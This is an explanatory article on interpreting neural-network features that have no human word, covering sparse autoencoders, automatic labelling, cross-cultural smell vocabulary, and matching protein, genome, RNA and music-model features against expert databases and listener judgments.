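# Explaining model features when humans lack words for the concepts involved

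## What it means to lack a word for a feature

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Its builders design the training procedure but don't specify what the network learns from it, and they often can't explain how it reaches its answers. Interpretability is the study of how networks reach their answers. One common approach is to record the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output, split this activity into parts called features, which each respond to some pattern in the input, and give each feature a name, called a label.

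Labelling has gone furthest with language models, but researchers also train networks on music, proteins, DNA and series of measurements, and some networks play games better than any person. In such models they find features that nobody has a word for. English may be able to describe the concept in several words but have no single word for it. The model may group things in a way that no person has thought of. Or the feature may be a by-product of the method, with nothing to name. Knowing where features and labels come from helps to tell these cases apart.

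### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each step of its computation, a network holds a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Studying the list one unit, or neuron, at a time is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the network has more patterns to represent than it has units, so it represents each pattern as a direction, which is a fixed mixture of many units, and the directions overlap a little. This remains a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough units for all the patterns.

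A feature, then, is a direction or unit in the activity that responds to some pattern in the input. To find directions without knowing in advance what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Write $x$ for the list of numbers to explain. The encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

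$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of weights, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activity, plus a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make the following quantity small, on average over many inputs:

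$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty: every active feature costs something, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

A made-up example with two numbers and three features shows the effect of the penalty. Let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, all of length one, and let $c$ be zero. Let the encoder weights be $(1, -1)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, with offsets $0$, $0$ and $-2$. For the activity $x = (3, 4)$, the encoder computes $-1$, $-2$ and $5$, and ReLU turns these into $0$, $0$ and $5$. The decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, so a single feature reconstructs $x$ perfectly. The sum $3d_1 + 4d_2$ also reconstructs $x$ perfectly, so the two would tie without the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.5$ for the single feature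 and $0.7$ for the sum, so training favours the single feature.

The same autoencoder reconstructs most activity less exactly. For $x = (3, 4.5)$, it returns $(3.3, 4.4)$, and the explanation leaves out the small difference.

The penalty favors short descriptions of the activity, and researchers hope that these correspond to concepts, but nothing in the formula refers to meaning. The result also depends on settings that people choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that features mix when there is too little sparsity and that the autoencoder discards information when there is too much. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activities, a rule that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* as a common choice in recent work.

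Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity. Up to 35% of the variation was therefore not captured by any feature, named or unnamed. In a sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any single neuron in the earlier layers, so most of the sampled features did not closely match a neuron already in those layers.

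### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features as numbered directions, without labels. To label one, researchers first collect its top examples, the inputs on which it is most active. Then a person or a language model looks for what these have in common. In the basic automatic method, which Peng and colleagues describe, researchers show a language model some texts on which the feature is strongly active and some on which it is not, and ask for the concept that only the active texts share. The answers are phrases such as "Byzantine Empire", "tax cuts or benefits for the wealthy" or "two-digit numbers in the 10–20 range".

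In the last step, researchers check the proposed label by having a language model mark which texts fit it, then comparing the marks with the feature's real activity. Templeton and colleagues used a variant in which a second model, Claude 3 Opus, graded roughly a thousand activations of a feature from 0 (the label is unrelated to the text) to 3 (the label fits the highlighted text cleanly). For the four features they tested this way, all chosen for their simple meanings, strong activations scored high and weak ones lower.

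This check tests only whether the label fits when the feature is active. Testing whether the feature is active whenever the label fits is harder, because it requires an unbiased sample of texts that fit the label, and because the feature may be narrower than its top examples suggest. A label can therefore do well on this check and still be too broad.

Features are easier to name in text models because the top examples consist of words, which often include the name of the pattern, and because the labeller, human or machine, has extensive experience with text. Other kinds of data lack these advantages. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) studies a model in which one token is about 20 milliseconds of sound, which is almost too short to hear. A protein model works on amino acids, of which there are twenty standard kinds,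 and a genome model works on the four DNA bases. Highlighting one leucine in a chain of three hundred amino acids, or one A in a stretch of DNA, tells even a biologist very little by itself. A point in a time series is just a number, such as 0.73.

Labellers can widen the window to ten seconds of music or a whole protein, but the top examples may then share several properties by accident. Ten music clips, for example, may have the same instrument, tempo, key or recording quality.

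### Human concepts, machine concepts and words

In 2022, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew the wider problem as two overlapping regions: H, the concepts that humans have, and M, the concepts that a machine has. The part of M outside H contains the machine-only concepts, which a model uses but no human yet has. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) builds on this picture.

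The picture needs a definition of "concept" that does not depend on language. A concept in this sense is a way of grouping cases that a person or a model can use to solve tasks. Barez and colleagues define the term similarly and add that concepts "need not admit a natural human description". Peng and colleagues instead identify a concept with a description in natural language, which is convenient for producing labels but rules out concepts without words by definition.

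Hewitt and colleagues assume that the set of human concepts (H) differs from the set of model concepts (M), and they expect that even concepts in the overlap differ on close inspection. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that Templeton and colleagues labelled "transit infrastructure" offers some support. It is strongly active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts. People would not usually count wormholes or through-holes as transit infrastructure. But the weak activity may come from an imperfect dictionary and have little to do with how the model groups things.

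People have many more concepts than words, and different groups have words for different things. Smell is the best-studied example, thanks largely to the cognitive scientist Asifa Majid. In *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018) asked 30 speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula, and 30 Dutch speakers to name the same 37 odours, each consisting of a single kind of molecule. The Jahai speakers gave 22 different answers, nearly all of them dedicated smell words, and took about two seconds to respond. The Dutch speakers gave 707 different answers and took more than 13 seconds. They mostly named a possible source, such as flowers or manure, and some described a scene, such as a house that nobody airs.

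The Jahai words group smells that an English speaker would put in different categories. According to *Odor–color associations differ with verbal descriptors for odors*, one word covers the fragrance of bearcats (forest mammals), perfumes and various flowers. Another covers the smell of blood, raw fish and raw meat.

It is unclear whether the Dutch speakers lacked only the words or the groupings as well. Majid and colleagues filmed everyone's face during the first two seconds of smelling each odour. For six of the eleven facial movements they coded, the same odours tended to trigger the same reaction in both groups, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.52. The two groups therefore probably shared a first sense of what was pleasant or foul, but this doesn't show that they would sort the odours alike. The comparison also slightly favours the Jahai, since the researchers picked the odours with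 Jahai vocabulary in mind.

A larger project confirms that the unevenness belongs to languages and cultures at least as much as to noses. Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world’s languages*, compared 20 languages using a measure of agreement called Simpson's index. If speakers give $N$ descriptions of one stimulus, and $n_i$ of these are of type $i$, the index is

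$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i (n_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

which is the chance that two descriptions picked at random are the same. With five speakers, four of whom say "musty" and one "lemon", it comes to $12/20 = 0.6$. Smells scored 0.31 on average among hunter-gatherers and 0.10 elsewhere. In Umpila, an Australian language, smell was the easiest of all the domains to name, and in Malay it was the hardest.

The same index would work for people who try to name a feature. A low score would show that they have no settled word for it, though they might still see the pattern.

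### Four ways to lack a word

To tell the possibilities apart, we can imagine showing someone a feature's top examples and asking them to predict which new inputs activate it.

Sometimes a person can sort the examples and explain how, but the explanation is longer than they would like. For instance, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on a misspelt variable name in a short Python program, which suggested that it detected typos. But Templeton and colleagues found it inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, on division by zero, and on functions that received the wrong kind of input. They settled on describing it as a feature for a broad variety of errors in code. English has no single word for that, but the lack of one causes little difficulty.

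Describing a concept with a phrase can leave its meaning unclear, though. Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, distinguish what a language can code from what its speakers can only convey. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has no word for blue, so a speaker might say that a blue thing has "the surface appearance similar to the shallow sea over sand". The listener has to guess how shallow the sea is, and whether the speaker means the colour or the texture. A long label for a feature leaves readers guessing in the same way, and two readers may expect the feature to be active in different cases.

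In other cases, people can sort examples but cannot explain the difference between them. People recognise a friend's face at once, yet Majid and colleagues note that it is extremely hard to describe a face so that somebody else could recognise it, while English speakers describe circles and squares easily. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about music and stories, where people often recognise and use a structure long before anyone describes it. Smells are only partly an example. Most people can name only about half of common household smells unaided, but according to *Is That “Mr.” or “Ms.” Lemon?* they do much better when they can choose from a list, so some of the difficulty is in finding a word they already have. When someone labelling features gets a blank answer from a listener, the question may therefore have been too open.

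A person may also be unable to sort the examples at first but learn to. In that case the person initially lacks the concept itself, and the feature belongs to the part of M that lies outside H but that humans can learn. The standard example is a set of chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to four grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues call this kind of concept alien but learnable. It is not always clear whether someone lacks a word or a concept. An English speaker who hears that flowers, perfumes and bearcats share a smell may need anything from a few sniffs to weeks of practice to recognize what the Jahai mean.

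Finally, there might be concepts that humans could not learn however they were taught. Jerry Fodor held that the human cognitive system limits which hypotheses people can entertain, and Levinson and Majid observe that, if so, some facts are impossible to put into words because they are impossible to think. John Searle's claim that anything a person can think can in principle be said does not rule out such facts, since it covers only what people can think. Donald Davidson raised a stronger objection. He doubted that anyone could make sense of a conceptual scheme that cannot be translated at all, because without a translation there would be no reason to regard it as a conceptual scheme. Similarly, someone who claims that a feature stands for an unlearnable concept needs some evidence that it stands for a concept.

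Nobody has established a case of this kind in a neural network. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move drew on a general concept people don't yet understand, but people might still learn it. They also mention changes to a prompt that look meaningless but drastically alter a model's answer. They doubt that people will ever be able to reason about these changes, but report no attempt to teach anyone to do so. Even a failed attempt would be weak evidence that people can't learn, since the teaching might have been poor or the pupils badly chosen.

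### Features that are not one thing

All four cases assume that the feature responds to one pattern. Some features don't, and then no label is missing.

The made-up dictionary from earlier shows how this can happen. Without its third direction, it has only $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so it has to represent the activity $(3, 4)$ as three parts of the first feature and four parts of the second. The first feature is then active on its own pattern and also on inputs that belong to a different one, and its top examples will mix the two. Real dictionaries can have the same problem. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers. It may split into two cleaner features when researchers train a larger autoencoder. A polysemantic feature like this needs two labels unless a better dictionary separates its meanings.

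Other artefacts leave gaps in what features respond to. The sparsity penalty is lower when a specific feature is active alone than when a general feature is active with it, so the specific feature can replace the general one on some inputs. Researchers call this absorption. In the example that Barez and colleagues use, a feature for words that start with S fails to respond to "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed that case. An exact description of the first feature would be "words that start with S, apart from these", followed by a list of exceptions that reflects the autoencoder more than the language model. Dead features are another artefact. They are almost never active, so they have no useful top examples. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained were dead.

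Dead features are easy to spot, but jumbled features are hard to distinguish from features for concepts far outside H. In both cases, the top examples do not seem to belong together, and no name comes to mind.

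## Matching features to expert databases of proteins and genomes

The top examples of a protein feature rarely suggest a label by themselves, but public databases describe individual proteins in detail, often position by position. An entry may record that one amino acid binds zinc, or that a stretch of thirty sits in the cell membrane. Researchers can therefore label a feature by finding entries that match its activity. They can automate this check for thousands of features and count how many match no entry.

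### Scoring a match

Most of this work uses protein language models, which learn by filling in hidden amino acids, called residues, in natural proteins. To match features to a database, researchers run annotated proteins through the model and its sparse autoencoder, which gives every feature an activity at every residue. They treat a feature as "on" wherever its activity exceeds a chosen threshold.

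For each annotation, such as "binds zinc", they then compute two fractions. Precision is the share of residues with the feature on that carry the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated residues at which the feature is on. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a feature is on at 200 residues, and 150 of these are among the 300 that the database lists as zinc-binding. Precision is 150/200, or 0.75, and recall is 150/300, or 0.50, so F1 is 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match.

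The calculation treats the database as complete, which it usually isn't. If 40 of the 50 apparent mistakes are real zinc-binding sites that nobody has entered, the feature is correct at 190 of the 200 residues where it is active, and there are 340 real sites. Precision is then 0.95, recall is 0.56, and F1 is 0.70. Missing entries can also inflate a feature's score. If the database lacks another 100 sites where the feature is inactive, recall falls to 190/440 and F1 to 0.59.

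### Swiss-Prot and the features of ESM-2

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied this method to the protein language model ESM-2, and a journal version followed in 2025. They used the smallest ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 neurons, and trained autoencoders with 10,240 features for each layer. The annotations came from Swiss-Prot, the part of the protein database UniProt that curators review by hand. The 433 concepts they tested ranged from binding sites and short motifs to whole domains, which are parts of a protein that fold independently.

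One feature was on at only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, and these domains are hundreds of residues long. On the 45 proteins in the test data with this domain, the feature's precision was perfect, but its recall, counted by residue, was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by domain, so that one hit anywhere in a domain counts as finding it, which raised the feature's recall to 1.

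The rule is reasonable but lenient. When recall is 1, F1 exceeds 0.5 whenever precision exceeds one third, so a feature can count as a match even if nearly two thirds of the residues it activates on lie outside the annotation. The label can also be much broader than the feature. From "Tyrosine recombinase domain", a reader learns which proteins to look in, but not what is special about the two positions.

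For each feature-concept pair, Simon and Zou tried five thresholds and kept the best F1. They split 50,000 proteins into two halves and counted a match only if the pair scored above 0.5 in both. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, covering up to 143 concepts. When they scored the model's own neurons the same way, at most 46 per layer matched, covering 15 concepts. These figures come from the preprint, and a later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, cites 2,309 features for ESM-2, so the count may have changed on publication.

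Part of the gap between features and neurons comes from the number of candidates. The gap is smaller as a share, at 25% of features (2,548 of 10,240) and 14% of neurons (46 of 320). With 32 times as many features as neurons, each concept also has many more chances of a good match. To test whether size alone explains the result, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers inside ESM-2, which destroys what it has learned, and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches depend on the model's training.

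The shuffled model yielded hundreds of features that matched a single type of amino acid. An autoencoder can evidently learn such features from the input even when the model has learned nothing, so a feature for leucine, though easy to name, is poor evidence that the model has learned a concept.

Across layers, fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot label. In each layer, at least 290 of the 433 concepts matched no feature. The model is small, so some of those concepts may be missing from its activity.

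Even the matched features often share a label. If 2,548 features cover 143 concepts, an average of about 18 features share each label, which doesn't show how they differ. Simon and Zou examined three features for protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, and found that each was most active on a different part of the binding site. Another three features were all labeled as a particular barrel-shaped receptor, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to that receptor, while the other two responded to barrel-shaped proteins more generally, so their label was too narrow.

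### Descriptions and missing entries

To go beyond Swiss-Prot's concepts, Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 randomly chosen features. For each feature, Claude received a table of about 40 proteins, in which the feature's activity ranged from none to high. The table listed the residues where the feature was active and most of what Swiss-Prot records about each protein, including its name, family and function. Claude wrote a description, then used it to predict how active the feature would be in a separate set of proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and real values was 0.72, which corresponds to about half of the variation.

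The descriptions were almost as accurate for features with poor database matches as for features with good ones, with a correlation of only 0.11 between a feature's F1 score and the accuracy of its description. One described feature responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a structural motif that biologists have named but Swiss-Prot does not annotate. Existing words can therefore describe some features that the database does not label.

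In this test, Claude predicted the highest activity in each protein but not where it occurred, and it could see the protein's name and family. A description that names the right family can therefore score well even if it misses the pattern within the family. Simon and Zou also left out features with fewer than 20 strongly activating proteins, so the result does not cover rare features.

Some apparent mistakes were gaps in Swiss-Prot, as in the zinc example. One feature is active on a single residue of the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix annotation, and InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix motif in the remaining protein. A second feature similarly revealed a missing label for a domain found in protein-cutting enzymes. A third suggested binding sites in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars, but Simon and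 Zou had no confirmation of these sites.

Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked whether standard tools would have found the missing annotations. Biologists routinely use a program called BLAST to search for proteins with similar sequences and compare their annotations, and UniProt has a second, automatically annotated part. If either already indicated the Nudix motif, the feature saved biologists no work. Both confirmed cases also involve concepts that already had names, which curators had not attached to those particular proteins.

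### Whole-protein labels, shapes and guided training

*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) matches features to properties of whole proteins. The MIT team expanded a model's activity into a much larger set of features, for example from 480 neurons to 20,000. They then had Claude compare the features with each protein's known function, family and location in the cell, according to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. The features most often corresponded to protein families and to certain functions, including several metabolic processes. One feature's description read, in part, "proteins involved in transmembrane transport of ions or amino acids".

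Labels for whole proteins are harder to interpret than labels for residues. Members of a protein family descend from a common ancestor, so they tend to share stretches of sequence, a fold, a function and often a location in the cell. A feature that responds to one of these traits will therefore correlate with the others and with the family label. Gujral seems to expect discoveries to come later. He told MIT that when models become far more powerful, "you could learn more biology than you already know" by looking inside them.

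Using more databases can help when one has too few annotations. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, matched 10,240 features against more than 20 annotation sources. They also checked whether the regions where a given feature was active in different proteins had three-dimensional structures that could be laid over one another.

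A jumbled feature is unlikely to pick out the same protein shape repeatedly, so consistent structure suggests that a feature responds to one thing, even if nobody has catalogued it. Silberg and colleagues found 615 features, about 6% of the dictionary, that picked out consistently similar structures in unannotated proteins from metagenomic data, which is DNA collected from whole communities of microbes. They used these features to link at least 8,077 unannotated proteins to characterised ones, and also identified at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure. The other 94% of features are not necessarily jumbled, because some useful patterns, such as a short tag that directs a protein to part of the cell, may have no fixed shape.

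*ProtSAE* (2025) uses annotations and other domain knowledge to guide the autoencoder's training, whereas other studies consult annotations only after training. The guidance is meant to reduce the number of polysemantic features by making particular features stand for particular concepts. This should make features easier to use when a biologist already knows what to look for. The method resembles a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a known property from a model's activity. However, a match between a guided feature and its annotation no longer shows that the feature would have emerged without guidance, and guidance towards known concepts cannot help much with unknown ones.

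There is some evidence that matched labels carry information about what proteins do. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matched features to annotations such as "ATP binding site" on normal proteins, then examined mutated versions. Proteins had lost more function in laboratory tests when the mutation reduced a matched feature's activity below normal at more residues. Neither the features nor their labels were based on those laboratory results.

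Recent projects use much larger models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) covers a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, compared with 8 million in Simon and Zou's. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* documents tools for a model with 6 billion parameters, including a dictionary of about 16,000 features with descriptions written by AI agents. A companion atlas by Biohub arranges 6.8 billion proteins by features instead of by curated labels. The share of features with descriptions is less informative when agents write them, because a language model can produce a plausible phrase for almost any feature.

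Biohub also explains how the size of the dictionary affects how specific its features are. One feature in a small dictionary might respond to all metal-binding sites, while a larger dictionary might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. If a database lists only "metal binding", the single feature would match that entry closely, but each of the separate features would have lower recall for it. So changing the dictionary size can change the share of unlabelled features even when the model stays the same.

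### Genomes and RNA

DNA is harder to annotate than proteins because much of a genome does not code for protein and the functional parts have no obvious boundaries. In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA and found features associated with several known elements. Some correspond to the boundaries between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, and others to elements of protein structure or to transcription factor binding sites, where proteins attach to DNA and regulate genes. Feature 19746 tracks prophages, which are viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome.

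Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) have since tested the prophage feature independently in *LAMBDA*, using 80 bacterial genomes that contain 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere, but in others it was noisy throughout or active mainly outside the prophages. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance, and is suited to targets that make up a small part of the data. After some smoothing and filtering, the feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activity and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool.

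That is a good result for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages. But anyone who had seen only the clean genomes would have given it a stronger label than the full results support.

The same study shows roughly how often apparent mistakes are gaps in the database. Genomic models flagged 305 regions outside the published annotations, each supported by at least two models. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed all of them by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the rest had a weak signal or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA, which share many properties with prophages. Likely prophages therefore made up 7% of the flagged regions, or 37% with the possible ones included. In the zinc example, 40 of the 50 apparent mistakes (80%) were real sites.

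In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on HyenaDNA, a small model of the human genome. They compared the features with transcription factor binding sites on chromosome 14 from the JASPAR database. Some features matched the sites of particular factors with fairly high precision, but recall varied, which they attribute to the complexity and redundancy of regulatory DNA. They give individual examples but no overall match rate.

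Other features matched single DNA bases, such as one that was active wherever the sequence had a cytosine. Guan and colleagues count these as evidence that the model has learned biologically relevant structure. Simon and Zou's shuffled model gives a reason to doubt this, because it had learned nothing and still produced the equivalent features for amino acids. The binding-site matches are more interesting, but Guan and colleagues didn't run a shuffled-model control for either kind of match.

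*SAE-RNA* (Kim and Nam, 2026) studies RiNALMo, an RNA language model with 650 million parameters. An RNA molecule folds back on itself, forming paired stretches called stems and unpaired ones such as hairpin loops, and databases record which positions belong to each structure. To label each feature, Kim and Nam gave GPT-5 the sequences and structures on which the feature was most active, along with a list of known motifs. The labels combine a sequence pattern with a structure. For example, "Poly-G [S]" means runs of the base G in stems.

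How informative such a label is depends on the background rate, meaning how common the labeled structure is in the RNAs. About 55% of the activity behind one "Poly-G" label fell in stems, but if stems made up half of all positions, a randomly active feature would reach 50%. A feature for A-rich hairpin loops, with about 83% of its activity in hairpins, is more convincing if hairpins make up much less than 83% of positions.

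Kim and Nam trained on only 10,000 sequences and found it hard to distinguish brief spikes of activity in long RNAs from noise. They also tried to use the features to analyse mutations, but found the features too unstable for reliable conclusions. They consider the method exploratory and think the most dependable interpretations come from comparison with existing annotations. *GENOME-FACTORY* (2026), which uses regression to link features of DNA models to measurements, likewise describes its interpretation tool as an initial step.

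### Lucky matches and uneven databases

Simon and Zou's search involved about 22 million comparisons for each layer, across 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck, around 22 would pass. Testing on the second half of the proteins would then eliminate nearly all of these, because a feature and concept that matched by luck the first time would be unlikely to match again.

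A second set of proteins is a weaker check when it contains close relatives of the first. If a feature responds to a quirk of one protein family, both the quirk and the family's annotation will appear in both sets. Simon and Zou sampled their proteins at random and describe no step to keep relatives in the same set. Lindsey and colleagues, who trained classifiers to tell viral from bacterial DNA, grouped similar sequences and put each group entirely in the training, validation or test data. They also tested the classifiers on shuffled sequences with the same proportions of bases, and the classifiers did little better than chance. Studies that match features to databases could use both checks.

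Simon and Zou also trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose features matched Swiss-Prot best. This is a sensible way to get useful features, but it means the 2,548 matches come from an autoencoder chosen for its agreement with existing vocabulary, and an equally accurate one might have agreed less.

The databases are also uneven. According to Das, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Functional classification of CATH superfamilies*, under 1% of proteins in UniProt had been experimentally characterised. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that, as of 2025, the main database of short functional motifs for organisms with complex cells had only about 350 curated entries. Lindsey and colleagues point out that databases of viral genes are biased towards viruses that infect common human pathogens. Matching therefore finds labels most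 easily for concepts that biologists have already studied most. Simon and Zou also had to drop rare concepts, which had too few examples to score reliably.

For the same reason, match rates from different fields are hard to compare. A DNA model may have fewer matches than a protein model because its features are less familiar, or only because its database is less complete. Unmatched features could reflect the model, the autoencoder or the data, and controls like the shuffled model only partly distinguish these possibilities.

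### The unmatched features

More than 80% of the features that Simon and Zou extracted from ESM-2 had no Swiss-Prot label, but a missing label doesn't mean that a feature lies outside human concepts. Some of these features respond to a single amino acid, and some to motifs that have a name but no Swiss-Prot annotation, like the hexapeptide beta helix. Others are probably too narrow or too broad for any one entry, and some will be mixtures or noise. Some may also represent biology that nobody has described. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, propose using features of protein models to generate hypotheses about mechanisms, which experiments would then have to test.

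Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* describes a search for new protein families among about 600 uncharacterised proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. The search used the overall activity of ESM-2, without sparse features. In a map of that activity, about 90 of the proteins lay far from every protein of known function and formed 31 tight clusters, as undiscovered families might be expected to do.

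A search of the wider databases, however, found near-identical matches for 94% of the 600 proteins, typically with 98% of the sequence in common. Of the matching entries, 82% were themselves marked "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical", so they did not help to name the proteins. About 10% of the matches gave a specific function. The original reference database had missed these mostly because the matching protein was bacterial, and so outside its scope, or because the entry was too recent.

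Only 32 proteins had no relative in any database, and just seven of them were among the 90 that the map had singled out. How unusual a protein was to the model had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether it was new. Lindsey and colleagues then predicted the structures of the 32 and found no new folds. Six resembled known folds, four were too short to form a domain, and 22 folded weakly or not at all, as disordered fragments do.

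## Naming sound and music features from examples

Music has no counterpart to Swiss-Prot, and Singh and colleagues point out that large collections pairing music with text are scarce. Researchers who want to label a music model's features therefore usually have a second model name each feature from the clips that activate it most strongly. *AND* (2024), which extends this approach to acoustic models, traces it to Network Dissection, a 2017 method for automatically identifying what individual neurons in an image model respond to.

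### Labels for MusicGen

Singh and colleagues studied two sizes of MusicGen, a model that generates music. They ran about 160,000 clips, most of them ten seconds long, through both models. They trained 40 sparse autoencoders, using four settings for each of five layers per model.

Singh and colleagues filtered out most of the resulting features before naming. They discarded features that were never active in their validation tracks and those active in fewer than 1% of tracks, which offered too few examples. They also discarded features active in more than 25% of tracks, which they suspected of being polysemantic. This left 4,697 features, only 170 of them from the smaller model. Half (2,344) came from a single autoencoder on an early layer of the larger model, and even there the filters kept less than 4% of the dictionary. The total includes some concepts more than once, since three autoencoders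 on the same layer each found a feature for distorted rock.

The discarded features have no labels because nobody tried to name them. A feature for a rare instrument would fail the 1% rule, and a feature for something found in most music, such as a steady beat, would fail the 25% rule.

For each remaining feature, Singh and colleagues took the ten clips with the highest average activity, joined them together, and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts audio. They asked it to name the shared musical concept in its own words. Separately, they ran the clips through classifiers from Essentia, an audio analysis library, which can only choose from fixed lists of genres, moods, instruments and other tags.

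To score both kinds of label, they used CLAP, a model trained on recordings and their captions. CLAP turns a sound and a text into two lists of numbers, $e_{\text{audio}}$ and $e_{\text{text}}$, which should point in similar directions when the text describes the sound. *Human-CLAP* (2025) defines the score as

$$\text{CLAPScore} = \max\left(\frac{e_{\text{audio}} \cdot e_{\text{text}}}{\lVert e_{\text{audio}} \rVert \, \lVert e_{\text{text}} \rVert},\; 0\right)$$

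If the sound maps to $(3, 4)$ and the label maps to $(4, 3)$, the score is $24/25 = 0.96$. A label that maps to $(4, -3)$ scores zero.

The Essentia tags scored higher overall, although the two sets of scores overlapped considerably. Singh and colleagues also compared four versions of Gemini and were surprised that the oldest scored best. It may have written better labels, or only labels that more closely resemble CLAP's training captions. The researchers acknowledge that CLAP has significant limitations as a measure of label quality.

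They then asked 80 people to judge the labels, 40 for each kind. For each of ten features, participants heard three clips, chose the best of several candidate labels and rated how confident they were that it described what the clips had in common. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the Essentia tags and 3.19 for Gemini's descriptions.

People were therefore more confident in the fixed vocabulary, but this doesn't show that its labels were more accurate. Nobody heard clips on which the feature was inactive, so a tag like "electronic" could inspire high confidence for any three electronic clips, even if the feature is inactive on most electronic music. Other evidence suggests that tags are broader than features. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) compared about 300 common music tags with the features of two audio models and found that tags corresponded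 more to bundles of features than to single features.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what MusicGen generates. They gave it the prompt "Simple melody" and strengthened one feature at a time. Depending on the autoencoder, 15% to 35% of the features made the output more similar to their own top clips, again as measured by CLAP. Some of these increases may be due to chance, so a listening test with a control is more informative. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips, drawn from the 50 features that had steered best. For each set, they matched one of the feature's top clips to the original output, the steered output, or an output changed by the same amount in a random direction. They chose the steered output 66 times out of 100 and the other two 17 times each. Listeners compared sounds with sounds, so the result doesn't depend on whether the feature's label was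 right, but it covers only the most steerable features.

### Four features that music theory describes poorly

Many of the MusicGen features correspond to familiar categories, such as taiko drums or baroque harpsichord. Singh and colleagues single out four others as coherent but poorly described by existing theory:

- "Electronic Beeps and Boops" is active on a variety of synthetic tones and glitches.
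- "Single Instrument, Single Note" is active on single sustained notes, whatever the instrument.
- "Oscillating Bell-like Timbres" is active on bell-like sounds that waver.
- "Romantic Poppy MIDI Piano" is active on computer-sequenced piano in the style of a pop ballad.

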